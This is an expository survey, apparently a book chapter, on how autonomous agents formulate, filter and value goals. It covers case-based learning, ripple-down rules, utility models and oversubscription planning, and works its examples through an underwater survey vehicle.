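A case records a past situation and the goal that suited it. The agent retrieves the case most like its present situation and reuses the goal. One case for the survey vehicle might be:

```
problem:   on strip 2; ping; explained by a hostile vessel in range
solution:  be at the safe point; high importance
```

Designers can write cases by hand, but an agent can also collect them. EISBot, a StarCraft program by Ben Weber and colleagues, searches recordings of expert play for the moment most similar to its own position, then adopts a later state from that recording as its goal. This spares designers most of the work of writing rules. The method suits a popular game with many recordings better than an underwater mission, because few vehicles have recorded an encounter with a hostile vessel.

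The agent also has to judge how similar two situations are, which is difficult because they can share dozens of facts and differ in the only one that matters.

### Learning from an expert

*Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) describes T-ARTUE, a trainable version of ARTUE that learns to make that judgement by questioning an expert. Each of its cases contains a problem and a solution. The problem consists of the state, the discrepancy and the explanation, which together contain 40 to 70 facts. The solution is a goal and its intensity, a number for how important the goal is.

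Every fact k in a stored case has a weight wₖ, which starts at 1. The similarity between the case and a new problem is

similarity = Σ wₖmₖ / Σ wₖ

where mₖ is 1 if the fact also appears in the new problem and 0 if it does not. A further formula adjusts the result for intensity, in a way that prevents an important case from winning on a poor match.

Suppose the agent has two cases, each with 50 facts. In one, a ship sheltered from a storm, and in the other, it carried on to port. A new storm approaches. The vessels have moved since the first storm, so only 20 facts from the shelter case recur, including the one that indicates a storm, compared with 30 from the port case. With equal weights, the similarities are 0.4 and 0.6, so the agent follows the port case and the ship sails into the storm. If learning keeps the storm fact's weight at 1 but reduces the weights of the other 49 facts in the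 shelter case to 0.02, that case's similarity becomes (1 + 19 × 0.02) / (1 + 49 × 0.02), or about 0.70, and the ship takes shelter.

The probability that T-ARTUE requests help is one minus the adjusted similarity of its best-matching case, so at a similarity of 0.9 it requests help about one time in ten. It always requests help at the start, when it has no cases. Because it cannot predict later states, it can request help only about the current one.

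T-ARTUE asks the expert two kinds of question. In the first, it describes the situation, lists the types of goal its planner accepts, and asks the expert to choose a goal. The answer becomes a new case. The second kind becomes possible once it has several cases with the same goal. It can then look for combinations of facts that occur in at least three of those cases and propose a general rule, such as "if there are signs of a storm, shelter ship 1". If the expert confirms the rule, T-ARTUE adjusts the weights in the matching cases to favour the facts in the rule. An expert who rejects every proposed rule has to supply a goal and its intensity.

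The expert can also criticise T-ARTUE's decisions after a trial. If the agent resumed its voyage while a nearby ship was asking for help, the expert can say that it should have gone to that ship's aid. If it chose shelter because of signs of a storm but also gave weight to a helicopter's position, the expert can mark the storm signs as the only relevant fact. T-ARTUE turns each correction into a rule and adjusts the weights accordingly.

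Powell and colleagues tested T-ARTUE in a US Navy simulator for training officers in anti-submarine warfare. They used two scenarios, Sub Hunt, which involved a ship in distress, submarines and mines, and Iceberg, which involved a storm, an iceberg and a foundering vessel. T-ARTUE trained for 30 trials in each, and the researchers repeated this ten times. They treated the performance of ARTUE, which used hand-written rules, as optimal.

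| | Sub Hunt | Iceberg |
|---|---|---|
| Trials needed to reach 90% of optimal performance | 5 | 15 |
| Average number of questions over the training | 26.9 | 11.2 |

Both averages are less than one question per trial. In Iceberg, T-ARTUE asked 90% of its questions in the first ten trials. In Sub Hunt, it kept asking questions throughout, and Powell and colleagues left explaining why to future work.

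Programs that the researchers called oracles answered the questions in place of a human expert, and in the main test they also criticised every mistake. The number of questions understates the work a person would have to do, because it leaves out the criticism. A person would also overlook some mistakes and sometimes give inconsistent answers.

The researchers examined the first of these problems by having the oracle notice only some mistakes. With less criticism, T-ARTUE learned more slowly but eventually did almost as well. With no criticism, it sometimes never performed well and could fail catastrophically, because it made a wrong assumption early that it could not correct by asking questions. The rule for asking helps explain this, because it relies on similarity, which measures how familiar a situation is, not whether the stored goal is right. An agent with a wrong case that matches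 well will therefore seldom ask about it.

### Correcting rules one at a time

*Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (Brameld, Castro and colleagues, 2024) relies on a human trainer to notice mistakes. The system runs in RoboCup Rescue, a simulation of a city after an earthquake, where a command centre assigns goals to fire crews, ambulances and police. When the trainer disagrees with a goal, they pause the simulation, or rewind it to the moment of the mistake, and choose another goal. They then select the facts that justify the change.

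Ripple-down rules are nested rules that grow by exceptions. The system starts with a default of no goal. If a rule gives the wrong answer, the trainer adds an exception to it. If no rule covers the situation, the trainer adds an alternative. The rules for roads grew in this way:

```
if true then no goal
   except if an agent has requested the road and it is blocked
          then unblock it
   else   if civilians are trapped there and it is blocked
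          then unblock it
```

A ripple-down system stores each new rule with the situation that prompted it. When that rule later gives a wrong answer, the system displays the stored situation beside the new one, and the trainer identifies the relevant difference, which becomes the condition of the next rule. Each correction is therefore local, and the trainer can read it. In T-ARTUE, by contrast, changing the weights can alter which case is selected in situations the expert never considered. However, T-ARTUE queries the expert when a situation is unfamiliar, while a ripple-down system improves only if someone is watching for mistakes.

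The trainer wrote the first rules using a small test city, where the system created 99 goals, and extended them using a map of Kobe, where it created 1,305. On a map of Montreal, the system created 1,380 goals and needed no further corrections. These results suggest that the rules carry over between cities in the same simulator. Brameld and colleagues do not report how many civilians the system rescued or compare it with another system, so there is little evidence about whether the goals were good.

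### Language models as proposers

A language model, which learns to produce text from very large amounts of it, may be able to propose goals that no designer listed. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one to guide an agent that learns by trial and error. At planning step h, the model receives a description of the task, ω, and the history of states and goals so far, τₕ, and produces the next goal:

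gₕ ~ π_LLM(· | τₕ, ω)

The symbol ~ means that the goal is sampled from the model's probability distribution. The goal is a phrase in ordinary language, and a separate part of the agent selects actions to achieve it. Designers often restrict the model to a set of goals that the agent can carry out. This excludes impossible suggestions but brings back a limit that the designers set in advance. The task description also still comes from outside the agent, so these goals are closer to steps in an assigned task than to the survey vehicle's retreat.

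In *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* (2025), a language model generates environments and tasks for training a robot's planner. This may widen the range of tasks the robot can handle, but it does not give the robot new goals during a mission. *Context Matters!* (2025) uses language models to relax goals that a robot cannot achieve as stated.

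Agents that find their own goals are still less common. *Autonomous Question Formation for Large Language Model-Driven AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent frameworks built on language models assume someone else supplies the task. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that current systems mainly react to prompts, preset objectives or rewards, and that their goal formulation is still largely domain-specific.

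A model's proposals may also lack variety. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and Perszyk, 2026) compared five models with people who chose their own goals while learning. The people explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or performed badly, and repeated runs of the same model varied little. Asking the models to reason step by step or adopt a persona helped only slightly. If this holds for robots, asking one model for ten suggestions may produce much the same goal ten times. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently.

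### Missing goals and too many goals

Addison (2024), in *la VIDA*, imagines a household robot that loses its family during a sea voyage and ends up on an unfamiliar island. Its battery is full and all its parts work, but there are no clothes to wash or floors to vacuum, so none of its goals apply, and a better way of valuing them would not help. Addison proposes giving the agent human-like motives for choosing goals. But the agent still takes those goals from a library written in advance and discards any whose preconditions do not hold. If the library contained no goals suitable for the island, the agent would still have none to choose from.

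A system can fail to produce a goal even when it has a rule for it. In one of Brameld and colleagues' rule sets, the system gives any unscouted building the goal "scout" and checks for fire only if that rule does not apply. It would therefore not produce the goal of putting out the fire in a building that was visibly burning but unscouted. A separate rule ranks firefighting above scouting, but it applies only to goals the system has already formulated.

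When an agent fails to generate a suitable goal, its log contains a discrepancy and an explanation but no suitable candidate. The agent continues with its old plan, and the same discrepancy may recur at every check. If a suitable goal is among the candidates but isn't chosen, the fault is in the valuation. Engineers can distinguish the two failures only if the log includes rejected candidates.

An agent can also formulate more goals than it has time to value. Suppose that each time the survey vehicle hears a sound, it formulates a goal to identify it. If it hears 40 sounds an hour and needs two minutes to value each goal, an hour of listening will produce 80 minutes of computation. In the log, the list of waiting candidates grows, the delay between a discrepancy and the decision it prompts gets longer, and some goals expire before the agent has considered them.

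Generating the goals can also be slow. The RoboCup server skips an agent's turn if the agent takes more than a second to reply, and Brameld and colleagues' system took between one and ten seconds. It applied its rules to every person, building and road on the map, and the Kobe map has more than 2,600 of these. Brameld and colleagues expect a less naive method to be much faster.

Robots that look for gaps in their own knowledge are especially likely to generate many goals, and Wyatt, Hanheide and colleagues argue that these robots will need a quick way to choose among them. In *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) suggest filtering goals before valuing them carefully. Each goal has an "insistence", a quick, rough measure of its importance and urgency, and the filter blocks goals whose insistence falls below a variable threshold.

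Norman and Long's alarms apply this idea to goals with deadlines. Each goal has an intensity, which rises in a straight line from I₀ at time t₀, the earliest sensible time to act, to I₁ at time t₁, the latest time at which the agent can start and still finish:

I(t) = I₀ + (I₁ − I₀)(t − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

The agent considers the goal when I(t) reaches a threshold, which rises as the agent gets busier. Suppose a customer will collect an order at 16:00 and it takes two hours to prepare, so t₁ is 14:00. The goods are perishable, so t₀ is 10:00. If the intensity rises steadily from 2 to 10 between those times, an agent with a threshold of 4 considers the goal at 11:00, and a busier agent with a threshold of 8 considers it at 13:00. An agent with a threshold of 12 never considers it. If the log doesn't record the goals that the filter blocked, that order will look like one for which the agent never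 formulated a goal.

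## Estimating what a goal is worth

After a ping, the survey vehicle has at least two candidate goals, finishing the survey and retreating. To choose between them, it needs the goal utility of each, a number for how much the goal is worth pursuing given its benefit, the resources it would use and its chance of success. A goal in the planner's sense doesn't include this number, so judged by the goal alone, a plan that finishes the survey in three hours is no better than one that takes three days and drains the battery.

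### What a goal implies about preferences

In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) worked out what a goal implies about an agent's preferences. They argue that an agent can have a goal and still prefer some outcomes in which the goal isn't met to some in which it is. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey might get them after a very long wait, or slip on a peel along the way, and many such outcomes are worse than going without.

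They propose instead that the agent prefers the goal "all else being equal". Describe each outcome by whether the goal γ holds and by everything else about it, β. Then γ is a goal if

(γ, β) ≽ (¬γ, β) for every β

where ≽ means "is at least as good as" and the comparison covers only values of β that are possible both with and without γ. Finishing the survey passes this test if a finished survey is at least as good as an unfinished one for any given amount of time, battery use and damage. The definition doesn't rank a finished survey and a wrecked vehicle against an unfinished survey and an intact one, because those outcomes differ in two respects.

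Some things that people would call goals fail the test. Wearing a raincoat is better than not wearing one in the rain, and worse in dry weather, so neither wearing it nor leaving it off is a goal. One remedy is to build the condition into the goal, as in "if I am out in the rain, I am wearing a raincoat". Another is to find the more fundamental goal, such as staying dry. Likewise, retreating is better than staying if the vessel is hostile and worse if it isn't. The more fundamental goal is to keep the vehicle safe, and the value of retreating depends on how much it contributes to that.

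The result also depends on how the designer describes outcomes. Wellman and Doyle construct a description in which any two outcomes that differ only in whether the agent wears the raincoat are both rainy, so wearing it counts as a goal after all.

A goal can also pass the test when its parts do not. Someone who wants a pair of shoes may have no use for the left one alone. Planners routinely split a combined goal into subgoals, but Wellman and Doyle prove that these subgoals need not be goals in their sense.

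Achieving a goal can even lower expected utility if the side effects outweigh the benefit. A list of goals also leaves many outcomes unranked. If the vehicle's goals are to finish the survey and to stay intact, achieving both is at least as good as achieving one, which is at least as good as achieving neither. But the list doesn't determine which goal to give up when the vehicle can't achieve both, which is the choice it faces after the ping. To choose, the agent needs to know how strongly it should prefer each goal. Ignoring all but one goal works poorly. Liu et al. (2014) found that an agent that counts rewards only on the way to a single goal misses opportunities and ends up with much lower net utility.

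### Deadlines, partial success and resources

If a planner simply maximises the probability of achieving its goal, will it also maximise expected utility? Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, show that this holds only when utility has two values, a high one, U₁, if the goal holds at the end and a low one, U₀, if it doesn't. The expected utility of a plan is then

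EU = U₀ + (U₁ − U₀) × P(goal)

which rises whenever the probability rises. Once costs vary, the two criteria can disagree. Suppose that a finished survey is worth 100, and that one plan finishes it with probability 0.90 at a cost of 30 while another does so with probability 0.88 at a cost of 5. The first is more likely to succeed, but its expected utility is 60, compared with 83 for the second.

Planning researchers had mostly ignored such differences. Haddawy and Hanks counted 67 papers on planning algorithms at three conferences in the 1990s, and 55 of them treated success as simply achieving the goal. That definition cannot express an instruction to arrive by noon if possible but not to worry about being slightly late, or to fetch three library books but bring two if the third is out.

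All-or-nothing goals are especially problematic when they are meant to last. The philosopher John Pollock gives the example of a planetary rover with the goal "always avoid sandstorms". If one storm catches the rover in the open, the goal can no longer be achieved, and the rover has no reason to shelter from the next storm.

Haddawy and Hanks build a utility function out of goals. For an outcome c it has the form

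U(c) = Σ kᵢ Uᵢ(c) + k_R U_R(c)

where Uᵢ(c) is the degree to which the outcome satisfies goal i, U_R(c) is the utility of the resources used, and each k is a weight. The degree of satisfaction can depend both on how much the agent achieves and on when. In one of their examples, delivering three tons of rock to a depot is better than delivering two, but less than two tons is useless. Suppose that three tons scores 1 and two tons scores 0.7, and that a delivery keeps its full score until noon, after which the score falls in a straight line to zero at 13:00. Three tons at 12:30 then scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Two tons at 11:45 scores 0.7, so the truck should leave early with the smaller load. For a survey, the uncertainty that remains about the region could serve as a similar measure of partial success.

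Adding the terms is valid only if the value the agent places on one does not depend on the others. For example, how much it values a goal should not depend on how much fuel it used to reach that goal. This is often approximately true, but it fails if the remaining fuel determines whether the agent can attempt its next goal.

A designer could avoid the restriction by writing an arbitrary utility function over complete outcomes. Haddawy and Hanks object that the planner would then have to finish each plan and work out all its possible outcomes before evaluating it. With a utility function built from explicit goals, the planner can estimate the value of a partial plan and drop it early. Haddawy and Hanks report two working planners that do this.

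The weights can change. *Towards a Motivation-Based Approach for Evaluating Goals* (Munroe, Luck and d'Inverno, 2003) proposes a way for an agent to set a goal's worth dynamically and to assign a worth to states that only approximate the goal.

### Whether plans can be ranked one at a time

Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, argues that an agent should not choose actions, or even plans, by comparing their expected values one at a time.

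The argument against ranking single actions is that the action with the highest expected value may not belong to the best plan, or group of actions. For example, an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a truck that can carry one ton. It could carry both in one trip and risk damaging the springs. Of the three possible trips (gold, silver, or both), the overloaded one may well have the highest expected value, because only it delivers everything. Yet if there is time, two separate trips are better. An agent that ranks trips individually will miss this, so it has to evaluate plans.

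Plans raise a different difficulty because they have no natural end point. An office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and office 1 is slightly closer. Delivering to office 1 is therefore worth more than delivering to office 2. But delivering to office 2 and then recharging the battery is worth more than only delivering to office 1, and delivering to office 1 and then recharging is worth more still. For any plan the robot considers, some longer plan is worth more, so no plan is the best. The robot could avoid this problem only by planning for the rest of its existence, and such a plan would be as unmanageable as a table of the right goal for every situation.

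Pollock's alternative is to evaluate a change to everything the agent already intends to do. If M is the combination of all the plans it has adopted and M′ is the same combination after the change, the marginal expected value of the change is

MEV = EV(M′) − EV(M)

and the agent should make the change if this is positive. The same goal can therefore be worth different amounts at different times. Recharging a battery is worth little if the agent is about to replace the battery anyway. In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock gives the example of a friend who offers someone vanilla ice cream on condition that they eat a dill pickle first. The goal is still to have ice cream, but the pickle spoils its value.

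A defender of ordinary ranking can answer that the office robot's preferences flip only because one plan includes the recharge and the other doesn't. If the robot recharges either way, office 1 ranks higher again. Pollock considers a cruder version of this reply, which forbids combining unrelated plans, and rejects it because the two-trip solution for the gold and silver is such a combination. The defender's reply allows these combinations because it only holds the rest of the agent's plans constant, which is close to what marginal expected value does. Pollock also accepts that simple ranking can work for a robot with a narrow job, such as delivering mail, if its designers limit the plans it considers.

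The values of two goals are comparable only if they cover the same period and the same remaining commitments. For example, retreating produces no survey data, so a survey vehicle that compared "retreat" by itself with "finish the survey" would undervalue retreat. It should compare finishing the survey now with retreating and resuming the survey later.

### Fixed priorities and weighted sums

The simplest way to value goals is to give each type a fixed priority. In an example from Vattam and colleagues, fishermen in the Gulf of Mexico hear of an explosion on a nearby oil rig and stop fishing to rescue the workers. A rule that ranks rescue above fishing is enough for this, and nobody has to specify how much more a rescue is worth.

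Such a ranking requires very little knowledge, but it leaves out probability and cost. If retreat always outranks the survey, the survey vehicle will retreat whenever retreat is among its candidates, whether the chance of a hostile vessel is 0.05 or 0.81. The rule that formulates the retreat goal then determines whether the vehicle retreats, so that rule has to reflect the risk accurately.

Numbers allow finer comparisons than ranks. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) defines a goal as a set of requirements with a value. In its example, running a hospital is worth 25 and requires medics, water and medicines, while organising a camp for survivors is worth 18 and requires a secure area and shelter. An agent can add these values to compare combinations of goals. But the hospital's value stays at 25 however many people are injured, and the agent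 gets none of that value if it has medics and water but no medicines.

A weighted sum lets the value respond to the situation. The designer chooses several factors, scores each goal on each factor from 0 to 1, and adds the scores:

score(g) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(g)

Suppose an agent rates each goal's importance, urgency and feasibility from 0 to 1 and adds the ratings using weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. An easy goal of middling importance and urgency scores 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.65. An impossible goal with the highest importance and urgency scores 0.50 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.70, so the agent chooses it over the easy one.

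Changing the weights can fix this case but not the underlying fault, which is adding importance and feasibility instead of multiplying them. A small chance of success should reduce a goal's benefit in proportion. This is another form of the independence condition from Haddawy and Hanks's model. Weighted sums are reasonable for factors that do add up, such as energy and time spent, though someone still has to decide how many minutes a unit of energy is worth.

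### Urgency and fitness

An agent with several standing drives also has to decide how much each should count at a given moment. *Domain-Independent Heuristics for Goal Formulation* (Wilson, Molineaux and Aha, 2013) addresses this with M-ARTUE, a version of the agent ARTUE that chooses goals by motive instead of by rules specific to its world. Its motives include achieving goals that people give it, exploring, and keeping its future options open.

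Each motive m has an urgency, which depends on the current state s, and a fitness for each candidate goal, which depends on what the planner predicts will follow if the agent achieves that goal. In outline, the score of a goal is

score(g) = Σ uₘ(s) × fₘ(g)

The formula is like a weighted sum whose weights change with the situation. The survey vehicle might have two motives, completing the mission and staying safe. Continuing the survey might have a fitness of 0.9 for the mission and 0.2 for safety, while retreating might have 0.4 for the mission and 0.9 for safety. The urgency of the mission stays at 0.8, while the urgency of safety is 0.2 before the ping and 0.9 after it.

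| | Before the ping | After the ping |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the survey | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.90 |
| Retreat | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50 | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.13 |

The vehicle changes its goal at the right moment, but the score for continuing the survey also rises, from 0.76 to 0.90, even though the survey has just become more dangerous. The scores therefore only rank the candidates at one moment. They can't show whether a goal is worth the effort and risk, or whether it is worth more than it was earlier.

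In tests with simulated rovers, Wilson and colleagues found that M-ARTUE performed about as well as an agent that formulated goals using knowledge of that world supplied by its designers, and that removing any of M-ARTUE's motives made it perform worse. This is useful evidence because such knowledge takes a lot of work to write. However, the tests covered only one kind of world, and general motives may do less well where success depends on a fact specific to the domain, such as what a ping means.

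The method requires a planner that can predict the consequences of each candidate goal, so the agent must plan for goals it will mostly reject. Cox objected to such planning before the agent has a goal. Shivashankar and colleagues, in the 2013 workshop volume, argue instead that producing plans for the candidates and comparing them is often the best way to decide which to pursue. They criticize M-ARTUE's approach for overlooking how achieving one goal may make a later one impossible. The approach also scores the consequences of success, so the chance of failure has no obvious place in the formula.

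An air combat agent whose trials come later in the field's history weighs its goals against a set of desires in a similar way.

### Expected benefit minus expected cost

The most detailed method estimates what will happen under each explanation of the situation and averages the results. If h is an explanation, o an outcome, U(o) its utility and C(g, h) the cost of pursuing goal g when h is true, then

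EU(g) = Σₕ P(h) × [ Σₒ P(o | g, h) U(o) − C(g, h) ]

For the survey vehicle, suppose that finishing the survey is worth 100 and uses energy and time valued at 30. If the unknown vessel is neutral, the survey has a 0.9 probability of success. If the vessel is hostile, that probability falls to 0.4, and there is a 0.5 probability that the operator loses the vehicle, which counts as −300. In the remaining cases, the vehicle survives but doesn't finish. Retreating and resuming later is worth 40 whether or not the vessel is hostile, after allowing for the extra travel and delay.

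| | Neutral vessel | Hostile vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the survey | 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 60 | 0.4 × 100 − 0.5 × 300 − 30 = −140 |
| Retreat and resume later | 40 | 40 |

If p is the probability that the vessel is hostile, continuing is worth

60(1 − p) − 140p = 60 − 200p

Before any ping, p is 0.05 and continuing is worth 50, compared with 40 for retreating, so the vehicle should continue. One ping raises p to 0.32 and lowers the value of continuing to about −4, so the vehicle should retreat even though the vessel is still probably harmless.

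The two goals are worth the same when 60 − 200p = 40, or p = 0.1. The safety drive in the previous section had a threshold of 0.2, chosen without considering these values. When p is between 0.1 and 0.2, that drive would leave the vehicle surveying even though retreat is worth more.

This method uses everything the simpler ones leave out, and each of its inputs can be wrong. The cost of losing the vehicle is the hardest to settle, and it has a large effect:

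| Loss of the vehicle counts as | Value of continuing | Retreat is better when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 60 − 100p | 0.20 |
| −300 | 60 − 200p | 0.10 |
| −1,000 | 60 − 550p | 0.036 |

With a loss of 1,000, the vehicle should retreat from every unknown vessel it hears, before any ping, because p is already 0.05. If the operator finds this absurd, either the figure of 1,000 is wrong or the survey is worth more than 100. Working through such consequences is a good way to check the numbers. The loss figure should also reflect the operator's attitude to risk, not just the vehicle's price. As Haddawy and Hanks note, someone may prefer steady, adequate performance to performance that is usually exceptional and occasionally catastrophic, and a utility function has to include that preference. An operator with one vehicle will usually set the figure higher than an operator with twenty.

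If the prior probability that the vessel is hostile were 0.01 instead of 0.05, continuing would still be slightly better than retreating after one ping. The example also simplifies the calculation by deducting the full 30 even when the vehicle is lost halfway. It compares only two goals and omits the option of listening longer before deciding.

Someone has to supply the utilities, or the agent can estimate them from preferences that a supervisor has only partly stated. In Wilson and Aha's model, published in the *Proceedings of the Ninth Goal Reasoning Workshop*, an agent directing several underwater vehicles weighs rewards against costs that depend on preferences. Their experiment indicated that some optimisation methods can make this trade-off in real time.

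A language model can supply rough estimates when nobody has measured the probabilities. In *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), a model takes pairs of a scenario and an action and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely the scenario is and how far the action would advance the goal if the scenario were true. The system combines the two estimates into an expected gain, subtracts a penalty for the travel distance and the length of any message, and picks the action in the highest-scoring pair. This method scores actions that serve a goal the agent already has, but a designer could score candidate goals in the same way.

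This scoring would be dangerous for the survey vehicle. After one ping, "the vessel is neutral, so continue" might score 0.68 × 0.9 = 0.61 before costs, while "the vessel is hostile, so retreat" can score at most 0.32. Each pair counts an action's results in only one scenario, so the winning score leaves out what happens if the vehicle continues and the vessel is hostile. The scale also has no negative values to represent the loss of the vehicle. The scoring is better suited to tasks in which a wrong guess leads only to a wasted walk.

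### Learned values

Agents can also learn what goals are worth by pursuing them. Jay Young and Nick Hawes did this for StarCraft in *Evolutionary Learning of Goal Priorities in a Real-Time Strategy Game* (2012). Their agent had drives that produced competing goals. They searched for good priorities with a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of priorities, keeps the best, and combines and alters them to produce the next batch. The agent learned different priorities for different conditions in the game and did much better when it could switch between them than when its priorities were fixed.

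Ulit Jaidee, Héctor Muñoz-Avila and David Aha took a different approach in *Integrated Learning for Goal-Driven Autonomy* (2011). Their agent stores a value for each goal it might adopt after a given discrepancy, and adjusts the value by reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards by trial and error. In its simplest form, the adjustment is

v ← v + α(r − v)

where v is the stored value, r is the reward the agent has just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The agent needs no model of why a goal is good, only a reward that arrives soon enough to connect with the goal.

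Updating values this way can make an agent give up on a goal after one bad outcome. Suppose the survey vehicle starts with a value of 60 for continuing after a ping, and α is 0.1. The first time it continues and is lost, the reward is −330, which is the loss plus the cost of the survey. The stored value falls to 60 + 0.1 × (−330 − 60) = 21. This is below the 40 for retreating, so the next vehicle with the same stored values will retreat from every ping and gain no more evidence about continuing. Retreating is the right policy here, but one unlucky loss would have had the same effect if hostile vessels had been extremely rare. To avoid this problem, a learning agent sometimes has to try goals that look inferior.

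Running those trials with real vehicles would be ruinously expensive. The true average value of continuing after one ping is −4, but individual results range from 70 to −330, with a standard deviation of about 145. To reduce the standard error to 22, half the gap between −4 and 40, the agent would need about 44 encounters, in which it would lose about seven vehicles. No real vehicles are lost in games and simulators, which helps explain why researchers have learned goal values there. But the values an agent learns in a simulator depend on what the simulator's designers assumed about hostile vessels, so the designers still have to estimate the difficult numbers.

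### Utility and motive in la VIDA

Most of these methods value a goal by its effects on the world. Addison's la VIDA, the system behind the household robot stranded on an island, also considers whether a goal suits the agent. The robot, Alfred, has a profile with five personality traits, ten values such as security and benevolence, and four needs, including achievement and affiliation. Every goal in its library has matching entries, so the agent can calculate how well the goal fits the profile. Alfred then looks for goals with both a good fit and high utility.

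The system includes several familiar ingredients. A goal's urgency grows with each cycle in which Alfred doesn't pursue it and returns to zero once Alfred selects it. The agent also estimates what a goal is worth to it as

importance × competence / difficulty

so the same importance counts for five times as much with a goal of difficulty 1 as with one of difficulty 5. As Alfred gains experience, it records how often each type of goal succeeded and how much effort, frustration and well-being came with it, and these records influence later choices.

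The utilities are constants in the goal library. For the experiments, Addison generated them at random once and reused them. Addison describes the goal values in the 2025 journal article the same way.

| Goal | Utility (0 to 20) | Difficulty (1 to 5) | Available to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 17 | 1 | Agent with motives only |
| Farm | 16 | 2 | Agent with motives only |
| Maintain itself | 13 | 4 | Both agents |
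| Clean an area | 10 | 2 | Both agents |
| Explore | 6 | 3 | Agent with motives only |
| Recharge | 4 | 5 | Both agents |

By these numbers, recharging is the least useful thing a battery-powered robot can do, and also the hardest.

Addison tested a version without the motivation system in the family home and a version with it on the island. Each pursued up to seven goals per session. The version with the motivation system accumulated more total utility on average over 100 sessions.

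The comparison can't show that the motives were responsible. The agent in the home had three goals to choose from, while the agent on the island had six, including the two with the highest utilities. If both had picked goals at random and always succeeded, the home agent would have averaged 9 points per goal and the island agent 11. A fair test would give both versions the same goals in the same world. Addison acknowledges that the starting values may explain the result and suggests repeating the experiment with many random sets of values.

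Even with that repair, utility would be a poor measure of success, because Alfred chooses its goals partly by utility. Given the same goals, an agent that ranked them by utility alone should score at least as high as one that sometimes gives up utility for a better fit with its personality, unless the better fit makes it fail less often. Addison used utility as the only measure because the version without motives has no well-being or frustration to compare. A measure from outside the library, such as how long the robot keeps working on the island or how much food it produces, could be used to test both the motives and the utilities.

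## Choosing several goals together with a plan

Suppose the operator of the survey vehicle also wants a photograph of a wreck in the region, and that every action is certain to succeed. As before, the survey is worth 100 and costs 30. The photograph is worth 12. A separate trip to the wreck costs 15, but one strip of the survey passes close by, so a vehicle already surveying can take the photograph for an extra 4.

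| Plan | Utility | Cost | Utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| Survey only | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Both | 112 | 34 | 78 |

An agent that scores each goal separately rejects the photograph, because taking it alone loses 3. If the agent instead plans for both goals together, it takes the photograph and gains 8, which is the photograph's marginal value in Pollock's sense.

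Separate estimates can also mislead an agent about how many goals it has the resources to achieve. Smith (2004), in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning*, gives the example of a Mars rover with 8 units of energy. Driving to either of two rocks takes 4 units, and driving between the rocks takes 2. Once the rover is at a rock, taking an image takes 1 unit, and sampling rock 1 takes 3. Estimated separately from the starting point, the sample needs 7 units and each image needs 5, so the rover seems to have enough energy for only one of the three. But it can drive to rock 1 and take both the sample and the image (4 + 3 + 1 = 8), or take the image of rock 1 and then drive to rock 2 and take its image (4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8).

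### Two definitions of the problem

Smith's name for this kind of problem is oversubscription planning. The agent has more goals than it can achieve, each with a utility u(g), and a limit b on what it can spend. It looks for a plan that will

maximise Σ u(g) over the goals achieved, subject to Σ c(a) ≤ b

where c(a) is the cost of action a. Van den Briel et al. (2004), in *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning*, concentrate on a version that subtracts the cost instead of limiting it. The agent maximises the net benefit of its plan:

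net benefit = Σ u(g) over the goals achieved − Σ c(a) over the actions taken

Both versions treat goals as soft, meaning a plan may leave them out. A planner can also accept hard goals, which every valid plan must achieve.

The two versions can recommend different plans. If the survey vehicle has only 20 units of energy, it can't complete the survey. An oversubscription planner would send it to take the photograph, which yields a utility of 12 within the budget. A net-benefit planner would keep it where it is, because the trip uses more energy than the photograph is worth. The net-benefit formula requires utility and energy use to be in the same units, so someone has to decide how much energy a photograph is worth. Oversubscription planning avoids that decision but ignores how much energy a plan uses as long as it stays within the budget.

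Benton, Do and Kambhampati (2008), in *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, stress that the best plan may leave out a goal the agent could achieve. In their example, a truck with three packages starts at A, and customers at B, C, D and E each want one. The deliveries are worth 50, 100, 300 and 100, respectively. Driving to C, D and E in turn earns 500 at a cost of 340, for a net benefit of 160. The paper presents this plan as optimal, but under the costs it lists, driving to E and then D earns 400 at a cost of 170, for a higher net benefit of 230.

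### How the search works

An ordinary planner has no usable plan until it reaches a state where all its goals hold. When every goal is soft, any sequence of actions the agent can carry out is a valid plan, including doing nothing, which has a net benefit of 0. Benton and colleagues' planner, Sapa-PS, therefore always has a valid plan and keeps improving it until the search finishes or time runs out.

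For each state s that it reaches, the planner computes

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g(s) is the net benefit so far and h(s) is an estimate of how much more the agent could gain from there. It continues from the state with the highest f, and it records the best plan found so far and that plan's net benefit, B. It discards any state for which f(s) ≤ B. The search ends when no states remain or when the most promising state has h(s) = 0.

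The simplest estimate assumes that the agent will achieve its remaining goals at no further cost. With the survey and the photograph, f is 112 minus the cost so far. Once the planner has found the plan worth 78, it can discard every partial plan that has already cost 34 or more. If h never underestimates the possible gain, the final plan is optimal.

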